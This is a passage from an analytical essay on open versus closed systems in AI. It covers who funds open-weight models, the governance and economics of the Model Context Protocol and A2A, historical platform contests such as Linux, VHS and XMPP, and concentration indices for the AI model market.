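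This helps explain why open models still handled most of OpenRouter's traffic a month after losing their price advantage in October. A business that sorts millions of customer messages needs a model that does this reliably at a low price, not the most capable one it can afford. Interconnects predicts that open models will do well in such repetitive work, while closed models will keep customers who bring new problems every day.

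### Who pays for open weights

Each new model needs a company or government willing to pay for its training. Meta paid to train the Llama models to help its other products. But in April 2026 it released a new model, Muse Spark, only through its own service, according to Epoch AI. Azoulay and his co-authors had warned of this change two years earlier.

Meta's Muse Spark scored 155 on Epoch AI's index, while Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released 12 days later, scored 152. The margins of error overlap, but Meta clearly had a model close to the frontier that it could sell. Jamison and Yu cite research by Habibi suggesting that companies have less reason to release a model's weights as its quality approaches the frontier.

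Other companies have also kept their best models closed. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before it released GPT-5. GPT-5 scored 9 points higher and stayed closed. Alibaba has released the weights of many Qwen models but kept Qwen3-Max closed. These companies can attract developers with an open model and still charge for a better one, like a platform owner that opens only part of its platform.

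Chinese developers now supply most of the leading open models. Releasing weights lets foreign customers run a Chinese model on American or European computers without sending data to China. The models also attract attention, which helps their developers raise money. The Chinese government's AI-Plus directive promotes open-weight releases, according to UC Today. By February 2026, people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models 942 million times from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, compared with 476 million for Llama.

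Nvidia has the simplest motive, since every popular open model creates demand for chips, whoever runs it. Nvidia releases its own Nemotron models, one of which was free on OpenRouter in December. Parekh reports that Nvidia also agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for about $13 billion.

Amazon can earn money when customers run Ergo on its cloud, and doesn't have to share that revenue with another model developer. The French company Mistral sells private installations and customised models, so its free models help it find customers. Lambert also thinks governments that don't want to depend on foreign suppliers will turn to open models, which could bring Mistral and similar companies more business.

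Jamison and Yu tried to estimate how much of the motive for openness comes from expected future benefits. Using data from Hugging Face, they found that the immediate benefits of openness covered less than half of its cost. They attribute the rest to later gains, as developers use a model and help its owner improve the next one. They inferred these gains, rather than observing them directly, by assuming that companies had chosen the most profitable degree of openness and calculating the future benefits that would justify it. If a company misjudged the decision to release its weights, this method would count the mistake as a long-term benefit. Meta's change of course is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

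Funding for open models is less secure than funding for Linux, which has many corporate contributors who can continue if one leaves. Each leading AI model depends mostly on one developer's budget. DeepSeek raised the price of output on its own service 2.3- to 4.6-fold in August 2026, and Interconnects predicted that Chinese developers would have trouble raising money as early as the end of the year. Customers could keep using the weights they already had, but the capability lag would grow whenever closed developers advanced, until another company released a better open model.

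## Open protocols for AI agents

A customer can switch AI models more easily if the new model can use the same files, calendars and databases as the old one. This matters most for agents, AI systems that use other software to carry out tasks. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a free specification for connecting AI applications to other software, and its main competitors adopted it within about a year. Some people expect MCP to keep the AI market open, much as TCP/IP let any maker's computer join the Internet.

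### How an assistant reads a calendar

MCP divides the work between a host, its clients and servers. The host is the AI application, such as ChatGPT or Claude. It runs one client for each server it connects to, and each server gives access to an outside service or data source. Most servers offer tools, which are functions the model can call, such as a calendar search.

Suppose a user has connected a calendar and asks when Thursday afternoon is free. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes the messages involved:

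1. The client sends the calendar server a `tools/list` message. The server replies with each tool's name, a description in ordinary English and the inputs it needs. One tool might be `find_events`, which needs a start time and an end time.
2. The host adds these descriptions to the text that the model reads, along with the user's question.
3. The model chooses `find_events` and fills in Thursday from noon to 6 p.m.
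4. The host checks that the user allows this, and the client sends the server a `tools/call` message with the tool's name and the two times.
5. The server looks up the calendar and returns one meeting, from 2 to 3 p.m.
6. The host passes this to the model, which tells the user that the rest of the afternoon is free.

If the user then asks to book a meeting, the server can reply that it needs confirmation first. The client gets the user's answer and repeats the original request with the answer attached.

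Another company's assistant can send the same messages to the same server, so the calendar company writes its server only once. The server receives the two times but not the rest of the conversation. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes this limit a design principle and leaves the full history with the host. This protects users from snooping by server operators, but it also lets the assistant's owner learn far more about each user than any connected service does.

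Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), launched in April 2025, lets one agent hand a whole task to another. Each agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it. An assistant could read an airline's card and ask the airline's agent to rebook a cancelled flight. The airline's agent would then choose the steps, perhaps using MCP to reach the airline's databases, whereas if the assistant used MCP directly, its own model would choose each step, such as searching for flights and then reserving a seat. A service that wants to keep control of its dealings with customers may prefer A2A. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that Huawei uses A2A between its phones' built-in assistant and the agents inside apps.

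### What a common connector saves

Without a shared protocol, every pairing of an assistant and a service needs its own connector, so five assistants and 40 services need 5 × 40 = 200 connectors. With MCP, each assistant and each service implements the protocol once, for a total of 5 + 40 = 45 implementations.

| Assistants | Services | Separate connectors | MCP implementations |
|---|---|---|---|
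| 1 | 40 | 40 | 41 |
| 5 | 40 | 200 | 45 |
| 6 | 40 | 240 | 46 |

If each connector or implementation costs $10,000, MCP cuts the total for five assistants from $2 million to $450,000. The saving matters even more to a newcomer, because a sixth assistant would need $400,000 of connectors without MCP and a single $10,000 implementation with it. But MCP saves nothing when there is only one assistant, so a company that expected to have the market to itself would have little use for a standard.

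The real savings are smaller because a service also has to check who is asking and what they may do. *Open Protocols Can Prevent AI Monopolies* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) noted that these checks still required separate work for each pairing. If that work cost $2,000 a pairing, adding the sixth assistant would cost another $80,000. MCP's developers have been working on the problem, and the notes for July's version (Model Context Protocol, 2026) acknowledge that authorization takes up most of the time people spend on integration.

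### Why competitors adopted it

Anthropic had a small firm's usual reason to favour compatibility. It had far fewer users than OpenAI in 2024, so few services would have written a connector just for Claude. OpenAI had tried to build its own platform with plugins and then a GPT Store, but neither attracted enough developers. Supporting MCP let OpenAI use servers that other people had already written.

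OpenAI and Google had announced support for MCP by July 2025. By the end of the year, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot were using it, according to It's FOSS's *Linux Foundation Launches Agentic AI Foundation with Industry-Wide Support*. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare sell cloud services that can run customers' MCP servers, so they can profit from MCP even though it is free to use.

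Monthly downloads of the main MCP software kits rose from over 90 million in November 2025 to over 700 million a year later, according to *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026). These figures are a poor guide to the number of users because automated systems often download the same software repeatedly. Calls to tools are a better measure. ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP calls in August 2026 as in January, according to *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), but the January number may have been very low.

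Much of the early use came from programmers. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) found that tools for IT work accounted for 90% of MCP server downloads up to February 2026. ChatGPT's growth since then has probably brought in more users who aren't programmers.

### Who controls MCP

On 9 December 2025 Anthropic transferred MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund within the Linux Foundation. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the fund. A2A, which Google had given to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, joined the new foundation in August 2026. By then the new foundation had more than 250 members, up from fewer than 40 at its launch, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

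Most of these members have little formal power. Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* lists Platinum membership, which includes a guaranteed board seat, at $350,000, but all eight places are taken. Linux Foundation (2025) lists the holders as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Gold members pay $200,000 and share an elected seat, currently held by a Shopify executive.

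| Group | Who belongs to it | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Governing board | One representative per Platinum member, plus the Gold seat | Budget, strategy and new projects |
| Technical committee | One representative per Platinum member | Reviews proposals for new projects |
| MCP core maintainers | Individuals, including employees of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | Changes to the specification |
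| MCP lead maintainers | David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, both of Anthropic | Can veto any decision about MCP |

Each project in the Agentic AI Foundation keeps full control of its technical direction, according to Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation*, so the foundation's board does not control the MCP specification. The lead maintainers appoint and remove the core maintainers. Under MCP's governance rules, they hold their positions as individuals, so Anthropic has no reserved seat. But while both lead maintainers work at Anthropic, its employees have the last word. Anyone may implement MCP, but it lacks the balanced process that traditional definitions of an open standard require.

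The veto would be hard to abuse, because MCP's licence lets anyone copy and change the specification. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI could together support a fork, as cloud companies did with Redis. Central control can also make changes faster. In July 2026 the maintainers removed the opening handshake between client and server, so that any of a service's computers can answer any request. The change forced some developers to rewrite their software, and a committee that needed unanimous consent might have taken years to agree on it.

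### The case that protocols prevent monopolies

Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss expect AI models to become interchangeable. They think companies will then compete over context, meaning the information about users and their work that makes an assistant useful. A popular assistant gathers more context, which improves its answers and attracts more users. MCP could weaken this cycle by giving a new assistant access to the same files and messages as an established one.

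They don't think a protocol is enough by itself. The web and e-mail both use open protocols, and Google came to dominate browsers and e-mail anyway. They therefore set conditions, which they develop in *Protocols and Power* (2025):

- **Access to data:** large platforms should let authorised developers read a user's data and act for the user, with the user's consent and at no charge.
- **Portable memory:** users should be able to take what one assistant has learned about them to another.
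- **Limits on use:** companies should keep intimate conversations separate from advertising, for example.

They model their proposal on European banking law, which requires banks to give licensed companies free access to customers' account data and payment functions. They would start with the major AI developers and the platforms that the EU has designated as gatekeepers. They admit that AI would be harder to regulate this way, because a user's context is much less uniform than a bank record.

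### Platforms that keep agents out

MCP can't make a service share its data. Moure and colleagues report that Salesforce (which owns Slack), Atlassian and Notion restricted data access for Glean, a company that helps AI search a business's information, while launching products that compete with Glean's.

A service can also support MCP but expose only part of what it does. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) cites a study of 116 official MCP servers, which found that most of their tools passed requests to an existing interface. These tools covered a median of only 19% of the available operations. Some companies may have left operations out to protect their business. Others may have omitted functions that few people need, or kept the list short because a model can choose more reliably from a few tools.

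An agent can sometimes get around such limits by using a website as a person would. The AI search company Perplexity offers an agent that shops on Amazon for its users. According to Campbell's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (2026), the two companies' dispute became public in November 2025. *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that a court temporarily barred the agent from Amazon in March 2026.

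On 4 August, an appeals court lifted the ban on Perplexity's AI agent. The court thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the agent had "accessed" Amazon's servers in violation of computer-hacking laws, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. In the court's view, the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site. The judges also wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). The court left its ruling in place in September.

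Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, goes too far in concluding that no statute now lets retailers bar AI shopping agents. The court was ruling on a temporary ban under hacking laws, and Amazon may have other legal arguments. The decision also doesn't require Amazon to build an interface for agents.

The ruling could still lead more platforms to offer an official connection. Moure and colleagues describe how American financial start-ups used to log in to banks' websites with customers' passwords and copy the data. Banks disliked this and began negotiating proper connections. The industry then agreed on a common standard, which now covers 114 million customer connections. If retailers can't keep agents off their websites, they may likewise prefer an official connection whose terms they can set.

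### Memory as a switching cost

Even with access to every outside service, a new assistant lacks the preferences and background the user has given the old one. Suppose the new assistant is worth $5 a month more to the user, but providing that information again would take five hours. If the user values that time at $20 an hour, switching costs $100 and takes 20 months to pay off. If the user could transfer the old assistant's memory in a minute, switching would pay off almost immediately.

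MCP could carry users' memories between assistants. An assistant can act as a server as well as a client, so it could let other assistants read its memory. Users could also keep their memories in a separate hub that several assistants share. Developers have built memory servers, but in August 2025 there was no standard for what those servers should contain. OpenAI didn't let outside developers read ChatGPT's memories even when the user agreed.

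The obstacle is mainly commercial, since a company with a popular assistant has little to gain from making it easier for users to leave. Moure and colleagues suggest that if companies refuse to cooperate, competition authorities could treat it as illegal tying when companies force users to store an assistant's memories with them. Even with a legal right to portability, users might be able to transfer only part of the value of those memories. Any assistant can use a note that the user is vegetarian, but a detailed profile that one company has inferred from years of use may not work well with another company's model.

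### Directories, extensions and bundled agents

The host controls which servers it connects to. The owner of a popular assistant could therefore create a directory of approved services, charge for listings or rank its own services first, all without breaking MCP's rules. Apple and Google are in a similar position with their app stores, from which they earn commissions.

The owner would also have a good security argument for reviewing servers. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the public MCP registry, which listed 21,643 servers in August 2026. Of the servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed what they advertised between versions, and 4.2% had redirected traffic to a different host under the same name. MCP does not alert existing users to the redirection, so a calendar server that was safe when the user connected it could later send private appointments to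 someone else. Most users couldn't detect this, but a company that reviewed servers might. Unlike iPhone owners, people who dislike one assistant's directory can use another assistant on the same device.

Companies can also add features that work only in their own products. *How to Prevent Open Standards from Getting Captured Again* (2025), from the research council where Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss work, gives two examples. Anthropic improved how its own software searches for tools but didn't add the improvement to MCP. OpenAI's Apps SDK, which lets services display buttons and forms inside ChatGPT, added poorly documented requirements that OpenAI didn't intend other assistants to implement.

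The companies soon agreed on a shared version of the Apps SDK. OpenAI and Anthropic helped develop MCP Apps, an official extension released in January 2026, and ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code all supported it within a month. Nalley (2026), who chairs the foundation's board, credits its neutral governance in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*. But the proposal was already public two weeks after the foundation's launch, so the companies had probably begun cooperating before the foundation launched. The case is still good evidence that a private extension can become part of the standard while competitors still need each other's developers.

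Bundling may be harder to undo with agents. Developers used to run an agent on their own computers and contact an AI company only for the model's answers, so they could change models without rewriting much else. Since March 2025, OpenAI has also offered to run the whole agent on its servers, and Google and Anthropic have introduced similar services. This avoids sending the entire conversation back and forth each time the agent uses a tool. But calls to outside tools still have farther to travel than calls to the AI company's own. If each outside call takes 0.2 seconds longer, a task that needs 50 of them takes 10 seconds longer.

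A developer who leaves such a service has to replace the agent software as well as the model. AI companies could reduce the disadvantage for outside tools by letting developers run their MCP servers next to the agent, but in December 2025 none of the major ones did. Developers can still run agents themselves, and Claude Code became popular partly because it works on the user's own computer.

### The market for models

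A shared connector such as MCP removes only one of the reasons to choose a large company's model. Once every assistant can read the same calendar, customers compare assistants on quality, price and memory. This helps a small developer with an excellent model, but it also helps a large developer that already has the best one. MCP does not reduce the cost of training a model.

Moure and colleagues' argument depends on models becoming interchangeable. This has only partly happened, since most spending still went to closed models in the latest figures. As long as some tasks need the best model available, its developer can charge for it, whatever protocol connects it to other software.

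That developer can also refuse to supply a competitor. In 2025 Anthropic temporarily cut off Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models when OpenAI was planning to buy Windsurf, a coding application. MCP gave Windsurf no right to use Claude, because the protocol covers connections to tools and data, not the supply of models.

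## What decided the outcomes

Nobody can say yet who will profit most from MCP. In several of the other cases, users settled on one system while another company earned most of the money. The table compares all seven cases. Desktops have two rows because the PC's hardware was open but its leading operating system was closed.

| Case | What was open | Main competitor | Who paid for it | Did it work before its competitor? | Who controlled complements and distribution | Who won | Where profits went |
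|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networking | TCP/IP | OSI | US government, computer makers | Yes | No single company | TCP/IP | Equipment makers such as Cisco |
| Desktop hardware | The IBM PC's design | Apple's Macintosh | IBM, then clone makers | Yes | Microsoft and Intel | PC clones | Microsoft and Intel |
| Desktop software | Linux | Windows | Volunteers, some companies | No | Microsoft | Windows | Microsoft |
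| Servers | Linux | Unix, Windows | IBM, Intel, Red Hat, cloud companies | No | No single company | Linux | Cloud companies |
| Smartphones | Android's core | iPhone | Google | No | Google and Apple, each on its own system | Android in units, Apple in revenue | Apple, and Google through search |
| AI chips | OpenCL | CUDA | Chip makers | No | Nvidia | CUDA | Nvidia |
| AI models | Weights | Closed models | Model developers, mostly Chinese | No | Closed developers for their own models, many hosts for open ones | Open in use on some services, closed in spending | Nvidia; closed developers get most of the revenue |
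| Agent protocols | MCP | Separate connectors | Anthropic, then its competitors too | No | Owners of popular assistants | MCP | Too early to tell |

### Does openness or quality pick the winner?

The open system won outright in four rows, lost in two and shared the market in two. The rule that open systems win is therefore about as accurate as a coin toss here. Windows and CUDA are the clearest exceptions. The table makes the rule look more reliable than it is, because OSI was open and lost, and so did the two Unix alliances, which have no row of their own.

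The claim that the better product wins is harder to test, because people tend to judge quality after they know the result. Linux is the best evidence against it. Adopters found Linux more reliable than Windows on servers, and it won there, but the same kernel lost on desktops, where it lacked applications. DEC's Rainbow 100 also improved on the IBM PC and failed for lack of compatible software. Counting the available applications as part of the product could save the rule, but would reduce it to little more than the claim that people buy what is most useful to them, which can't predict which system will attract the applications.

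A third explanation, that the first working and cheap product wins, fits TCP/IP's victory over OSI very well but fits almost every other case badly. Linux succeeded on servers although it arrived long after Unix, and being free didn't help it on desktops. The iPhone came before Android and was expensive, yet Apple still earns most of the profit from phones. MCP prevailed although OpenAI's plugins came first.

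Part of this rule still holds. In these cases, no specification that existed only on paper beat a product that people could already use. This finding is modest because only OSI is a real test of it.

The table also suggests that an open system loses when its competitor controls the complements that buyers need. Linux lost to Microsoft, which had the applications, and OpenCL lost to Nvidia, which had the tuned routines. Open systems won in Internet servers and in networking between different makers' machines, where no company had that kind of control. The PC clones also fit this rule, because Microsoft and Intel controlled what the clone makers needed but wanted to sell it to as many PC makers as possible. Amazon's version of Android failed on phones partly because Google controlled the apps.

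### When companies share a cost

Linux on servers suggests that openness wins where large buyers share a cost that does not set them apart. A simple calculation shows when sharing makes sense. Suppose n companies each need some software that would cost C to build alone. A shared version costs more, say k times C, because it has to suit everyone. If the companies split this equally, each saves:

C − k × C ÷ n

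A company gains from sharing if this saving is larger than the extra profit it would make by keeping a better version to itself. If C is $100 million, k is 3 and there are ten companies, each saves $70 million. Adding partners increases the saving, but it can never exceed $100 million. If a private version would bring in $150 million of extra profit, sharing isn't worthwhile however many partners join.

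Cloud customers rarely choose a provider for its kernel, so Amazon and Google lose little by both improving Linux. Chip makers had less reason to share their best work on OpenCL, because a chip sells better when its software runs faster. MCP is more like Linux, because a calendar connector is worth more to an AI company when every calendar service supports the protocol.

Sharing costs was neither sufficient nor necessary for success. OSI failed even though many governments and companies shared its cost. The Unix alliances also shared costs and failed, although their members had reasons to keep their systems different. The clone makers won by copying IBM's design and buying the same parts, and Android succeeded although Google paid for most of it.

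So the rule is more useful for explaining who will maintain an open system once it works. It can also become circular, because an observer can always conclude that whatever companies share didn't set them apart. To use the rule for prediction, one has to ask beforehand whether customers would pay more for a company's own version.

### Who collects the profit

The last candidate explanation is that an open layer enriches the owner of the scarce layer next to it. The management scholar Clayton Christensen proposed a similar idea in 2003, which he called the "law of conservation of attractive profits". He argued that when one layer becomes a commodity, the chance to earn high profits usually moves to a neighbouring layer. PC clones enriched Microsoft, Linux helped the cloud companies, and Android protected Google's search business.

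Red Hat is a partial exception, because it became worth $34 billion by selling support for the open layer itself. Cisco is harder to explain, because its competitors could use the same open protocols. It must have had something that customers could not easily get elsewhere, perhaps its range of products and its support for large networks, but few people could have identified this in advance. A fairer test of scarcity is to ask beforehand how long a well-funded competitor would need to match a layer, because calling the layer scarce on the grounds that its owner became rich explains nothing. By that test, Windows and its 70,000 applications were clearly scarce in 1998, and so are the largest clouds' data centres today.

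If no neighbouring layer is scarce, customers may keep most of the gain, as they can when many hosts offer the same open-weight model. The rule does not apply to Apple's profits, because Apple kept sole control of the iPhone's hardware, operating system and app store.

### Access and control in handheld computers

A platform's owner can let outsiders build on it without giving them control over it, but these rules treat "open" as a single quality. *Open Platform Strategies and Innovation* (Boudreau 2010) measures these two kinds of openness separately. It covers 21 handheld computing systems, the forerunners of today's smartphones, from 1990 to 2004, and relates each owner's policies to how quickly new devices appeared.

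Granting access meant letting independent hardware companies make devices for the system. Giving up control went further and let outsiders make some of the decisions about the operating system itself. In 1998, for example, the British company Psion moved its handheld operating system into Symbian, a joint venture with phone makers including Nokia and Ericsson.

Granting access to a system sped up the development of new devices by as much as five times, depending on how much access the owner granted and how. Giving up control as well had an additional effect about a tenth as large. If a closed system had two new devices a year, a fivefold increase would add eight, and giving up control would add less than one more.

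Owners may choose to open their platforms when they expect the market to grow, so some of the increase might have happened anyway. The study also counts devices rather than sales or profits, and the iPhone later became very profitable without this kind of access.

Still, the result fits what happened to Windows and Android, which both attracted enormous numbers of outside companies while a single owner kept control of each. A later study of the same industry, *Platform Boundary Choices & Governance*, found that most successful owners opened up to outside developers while still coordinating the whole system. Access seems to matter much more than shared control for getting more products made, but shared control makes it harder for the owner to withdraw that access later.

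### The web against AOL and MSN

Three older contests help test the rules that survived. In the early 1990s, America Online (AOL) and its competitors sold access to their own news, shopping and chat rooms. They had paying members before most people had heard of the web. Microsoft launched a similar service, MSN, with Windows 95.

The web was open in almost every role. In 1993 the physics laboratory CERN gave up its rights to the original software, so anyone could write a browser or run a server. A publisher needed a contract to appear on AOL but could set up a website without permission. Website owners also shared the work on Apache, a web server program. This fits the rule about shared costs, since few visitors know or care which server program a site uses.

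Thousands of small companies sold plain Internet connections, so AOL's members could have left if it had kept them off the web. This weakened AOL's apparent control of distribution to millions of homes, which might otherwise have favoured it under the rule about complements. AOL added a browser in 1995, and its members could then take up the web gradually, without giving up AOL's e-mail or chat rooms. This may have been the web's most important advantage, and none of the surviving rules includes it.

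Microsoft rebuilt MSN around the web in 1996. It had also given AOL a place on the Windows desktop, next to MSN, in return for AOL's use of Internet Explorer. AOL at first benefited from the web's success by selling people access to an open network, and its membership grew from about 5 million in early 1996 to more than 26 million in the United States in 2002. Then cable and telephone companies offered faster connections, and AOL's members left. AOL's profits lasted only as long as easy Internet access was scarce, as the rule about neighbouring layers would predict.

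### VHS against Betamax

Sony introduced its Betamax video recorder in 1975, and the Victor Company of Japan (JVC) followed with VHS in 1976. The formats were similar, but a tape made for one would not play on the other. *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992) reports that Betamax fell behind VHS in 1978 and continued to decline. Sony began making VHS recorders in 1988.

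JVC owned VHS and decided who could have a licence, though people often describe the format's victory over Betamax as one for the more open format. JVC recruited more manufacturers, including the much larger Matsushita, but Sony also licensed Betamax to Toshiba, Sanyo and others. Both groups of manufacturers shared a format, so the rule about shared costs doesn't help much here. Neither side controlled the films that people wanted to watch. VHS's simpler advantage was that its first tapes recorded for two hours, long enough for most films, while Betamax tapes lasted one. Betamax also went on sale first, so the result counts against the idea that the first working product wins.

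Park (2004), in *Strategic Maneuvering and Standardization*, simulated how the American market might have developed under other conditions to test the common claim that VHS became unbeatable once enough people owned it. The simulations showed no critical mass that made the outcome irreversible, although Sony's countermoves interrupted the rise of VHS only temporarily.

The earlier example of Systems A and B shows that tipping makes a comeback expensive but not impossible. Even when System B has 80% of users, System A's owner could still attract new buyers with a discount of more than 1.8. The discount needed rises as System B's share grows.

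The rule about profits fits this case much better. Because so many companies made VHS recorders, the machines became cheap, and JVC kept only a modest part of the gains. Films were the scarce complement. Hollywood studios had sued Sony to stop people from recording television and lost in the Supreme Court in 1984, but by the end of the decade they were earning more from video than from American cinemas.

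### XMPP against WhatsApp

XMPP, a chat standard that began in 1999 as Jabber, works much like e-mail. Anyone can run a server, and users of different servers can exchange messages. Google's chat service connected to other XMPP servers from 2006, but the service that replaced it in 2013 did not. WhatsApp, which started in 2009, used a modified version of XMPP but did not connect to other services. It found users' friends through the phone numbers in their address books. In 2014, Facebook (now Meta) agreed to buy it for $19 billion.

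XMPP was free and had worked for ten years before WhatsApp existed, so "first and cheap" again predicts the wrong winner. The cost-sharing rule predicts the result correctly. A chat company's most valuable asset is the number of people its users can reach, and a large company loses that advantage if it connects to its competitors. The rule about complements also predicts that WhatsApp would win once it had grown, but it doesn't explain why a new service overtook the older ones.

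The European Union has since tried to obtain by law what XMPP could not achieve in the market. The European Commission's *Messaging Interoperability* sets out the duty. Under the Digital Markets Act, Meta must connect WhatsApp and Messenger to other messaging services on request and free of charge. It has three months to meet a reasonable request. The duty grows in stages:

| What WhatsApp must support | From | First connection |
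|---|---|---|
| Messages between two people | 7 March 2024 | November 2025 |
| Group chats | 7 September 2025 | By December 2026 |
| Voice and video calls | 7 September 2027 | Not yet due |

Meta's *Messaging Interoperability* (2025) named BirdyChat and Haiket as the first two services to connect to WhatsApp. Stan (2026), in *WhatsApp users in Europe can now join group chats from another app*, reports that in December 2026 these were still the only partners Meta had named, and neither was a major competitor. Only BirdyChat, now called Balsio, supported group chats. WhatsApp users also have to turn on chats with other apps before people on those apps can message them.

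Some of the delay comes from competitors that don't want to connect. Threema, a messaging app that lets people use anonymous identifiers, has refused to connect with WhatsApp. It says WhatsApp's reliance on phone numbers would weaken its users' privacy, and that it can't check what WhatsApp does with their data. Threema also has a commercial reason to refuse, because it makes its money by selling the app, and fewer WhatsApp users would buy it if they could reach their friends on Threema without it.

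This seems to contradict Katz and Shapiro's finding that firms with small networks tend to favour compatibility. In their model, each customer buys one product, so a small firm needs compatibility to offer a large network. But people can use several chat apps. Suppose someone has 95 friends on WhatsApp and five on Threema. If the apps don't connect, this person needs both, and Threema makes a sale. If they do, either app reaches all 100 friends, and most people would probably keep the one they already have.

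Critics also object to the kind of openness Meta offers. In *Open Letter to Meta*, Meijer (2025) complains of confidentiality agreements, proprietary interfaces and central control. The XMPP Standards Foundation, which issued the letter and maintains the XMPP standard, argues in its *Detailed technical briefing* (2025) that Meta should adopt XMPP instead. Threema similarly complains that outsiders must build "a light version of Meta's chat app" into their own apps.

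In Boudreau's terms, the law required access and left control with Meta. Access led to many new handheld devices, but so far very few chat apps have connected to WhatsApp. The difference may lie in who wanted access. For a company that made handheld computers, access opened a new market among the operating system's users. A chat app that connects to WhatsApp helps its users reach more people but may lose its own reason to exist. AI companies, whose chatbots add something to WhatsApp, wanted access badly enough that the Commission stepped in. According to Stan, it ordered Meta in June 2026 to restore their access within five working days.

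The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) is more favourable to the messaging duty, noting that new providers, including a small European company, have entered the market. But it concludes that extending the duty to social networks would be premature. An outside study for the Commission found limited demand for connections between social networks and greater technical difficulties than with messaging, and the messaging rules had not applied for long enough to judge them.

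### How far to trust the rules

Eight rows are very few for testing five or six rules. If each outcome were a coin toss, a rule with no value would still get at least six of the eight right about 14% of the time. With five independent rules of this kind, the chance that at least one would do so is about 54%. The rules and the three extra contests also came from people who already knew how the cases ended, so none of this is a blind test.

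The cases are famous, which biases the sample towards large markets and clear winners. Many open standards and closed products never attracted enough users for anyone to write their history. The cases are also not independent. The web runs on TCP/IP, Android uses the Linux kernel, and the cloud companies that made Linux successful grew out of the web.

People also tend to call a winner "open" afterwards. VHS is the clearest example, since JVC licensed it on terms similar in kind to Sony's for Betamax. If Betamax had won, people might now cite Sony's licences to Toshiba and Sanyo as evidence for openness. Which side appears to have won also depends on the date. In 2007 an observer could reasonably have judged Windows the winner in the server market, and in 1998 AOL looked like one of the Internet's great winners.

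## What the record predicts about concentration in frontier AI

A forecast has to start from the current positions of today's AI leaders, though they could prove as temporary as AOL. Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on AI models through APIs, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%, according to *2026* (2026), the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures' yearly report on business spending. A year earlier their shares were 40%, 27% and 21%. Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic, so it has reason to welcome the result.

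### How concentrated is the market?

The sum of squared percentage shares, used earlier for the cloud, is called the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. The three largest model developers contribute:

55² + 31² + 9² = 3,025 + 961 + 81 = 4,067

The remaining 5% of spending can add at most 25 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The total is about the same as for a market with two and a half equal-sized firms. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800.

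| Market | Index |
|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure, third quarter of 2026 | About 1,370 |
| Business spending on AI models, 2025 | About 2,800 |
| Business spending on AI models, 2026 | About 4,070 |
| AI computing capacity, end of 2025 | Over 4,400 |
| Operating systems for Intel-compatible PCs, late 1990s | Over 9,000 |

These figures for AI models leave out consumer subscriptions, where ChatGPT is strong, but total revenue is similarly concentrated. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts annualized revenue in August at over $40 billion for OpenAI and a reported $65 billion for Anthropic. *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026) gives a third-quarter figure for Anthropic that fits that rate. The index would fall below 1,800 only if all other developers together earned about $75 billion a year, spread over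 many small firms, which seems very unlikely.

More recent revenue figures for OpenAI conflict, though two companies earn most of the money on either figure. Parekh's late-November figure was about $70 billion a year, while the Wall Street Journal reported about $50 billion. Part of the difference is probably accounting, since a company can count all of the sales made through partners or only its own share.

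Counting each host of open-weight models as a separate supplier hardly changes the index for spending, because open models receive only 4% of spending. They would add 16 points to the index if counted as one supplier, and less than 2 points if their share were split equally among ten hosts.

The hosts affect the index more if it is based on usage. Open models handle 19% of business usage, according to Menlo Ventures. If the closed developers split the rest in proportion to their revenue, the index would be about 3,300 counting open models as one supplier and 2,900 counting ten hosts separately. On OpenRouter, open models processed 71.7% of tokens in November. If 20 hosts split that share equally and three closed developers split the rest equally, the index would be only about 520.

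LMMarketCap's *Provider Market Share Tracker* reports an index of 779 and calls the market competitive. But the index is based on how many models each company offers, so a company with 50 unused models would look larger than one with a single popular model.

A concentrated market can still be unstable. In a year, 19 percentage points of business spending moved from Google and smaller suppliers to Anthropic and OpenAI, whereas Microsoft kept at least 90% of PC operating systems for a decade. On 30 November, OpenRouter's customers spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026). Windows never lost its lead to a rival in this way, although the OpenRouter figure covers only one day on a service built for switching between models.

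### Three predictions from history

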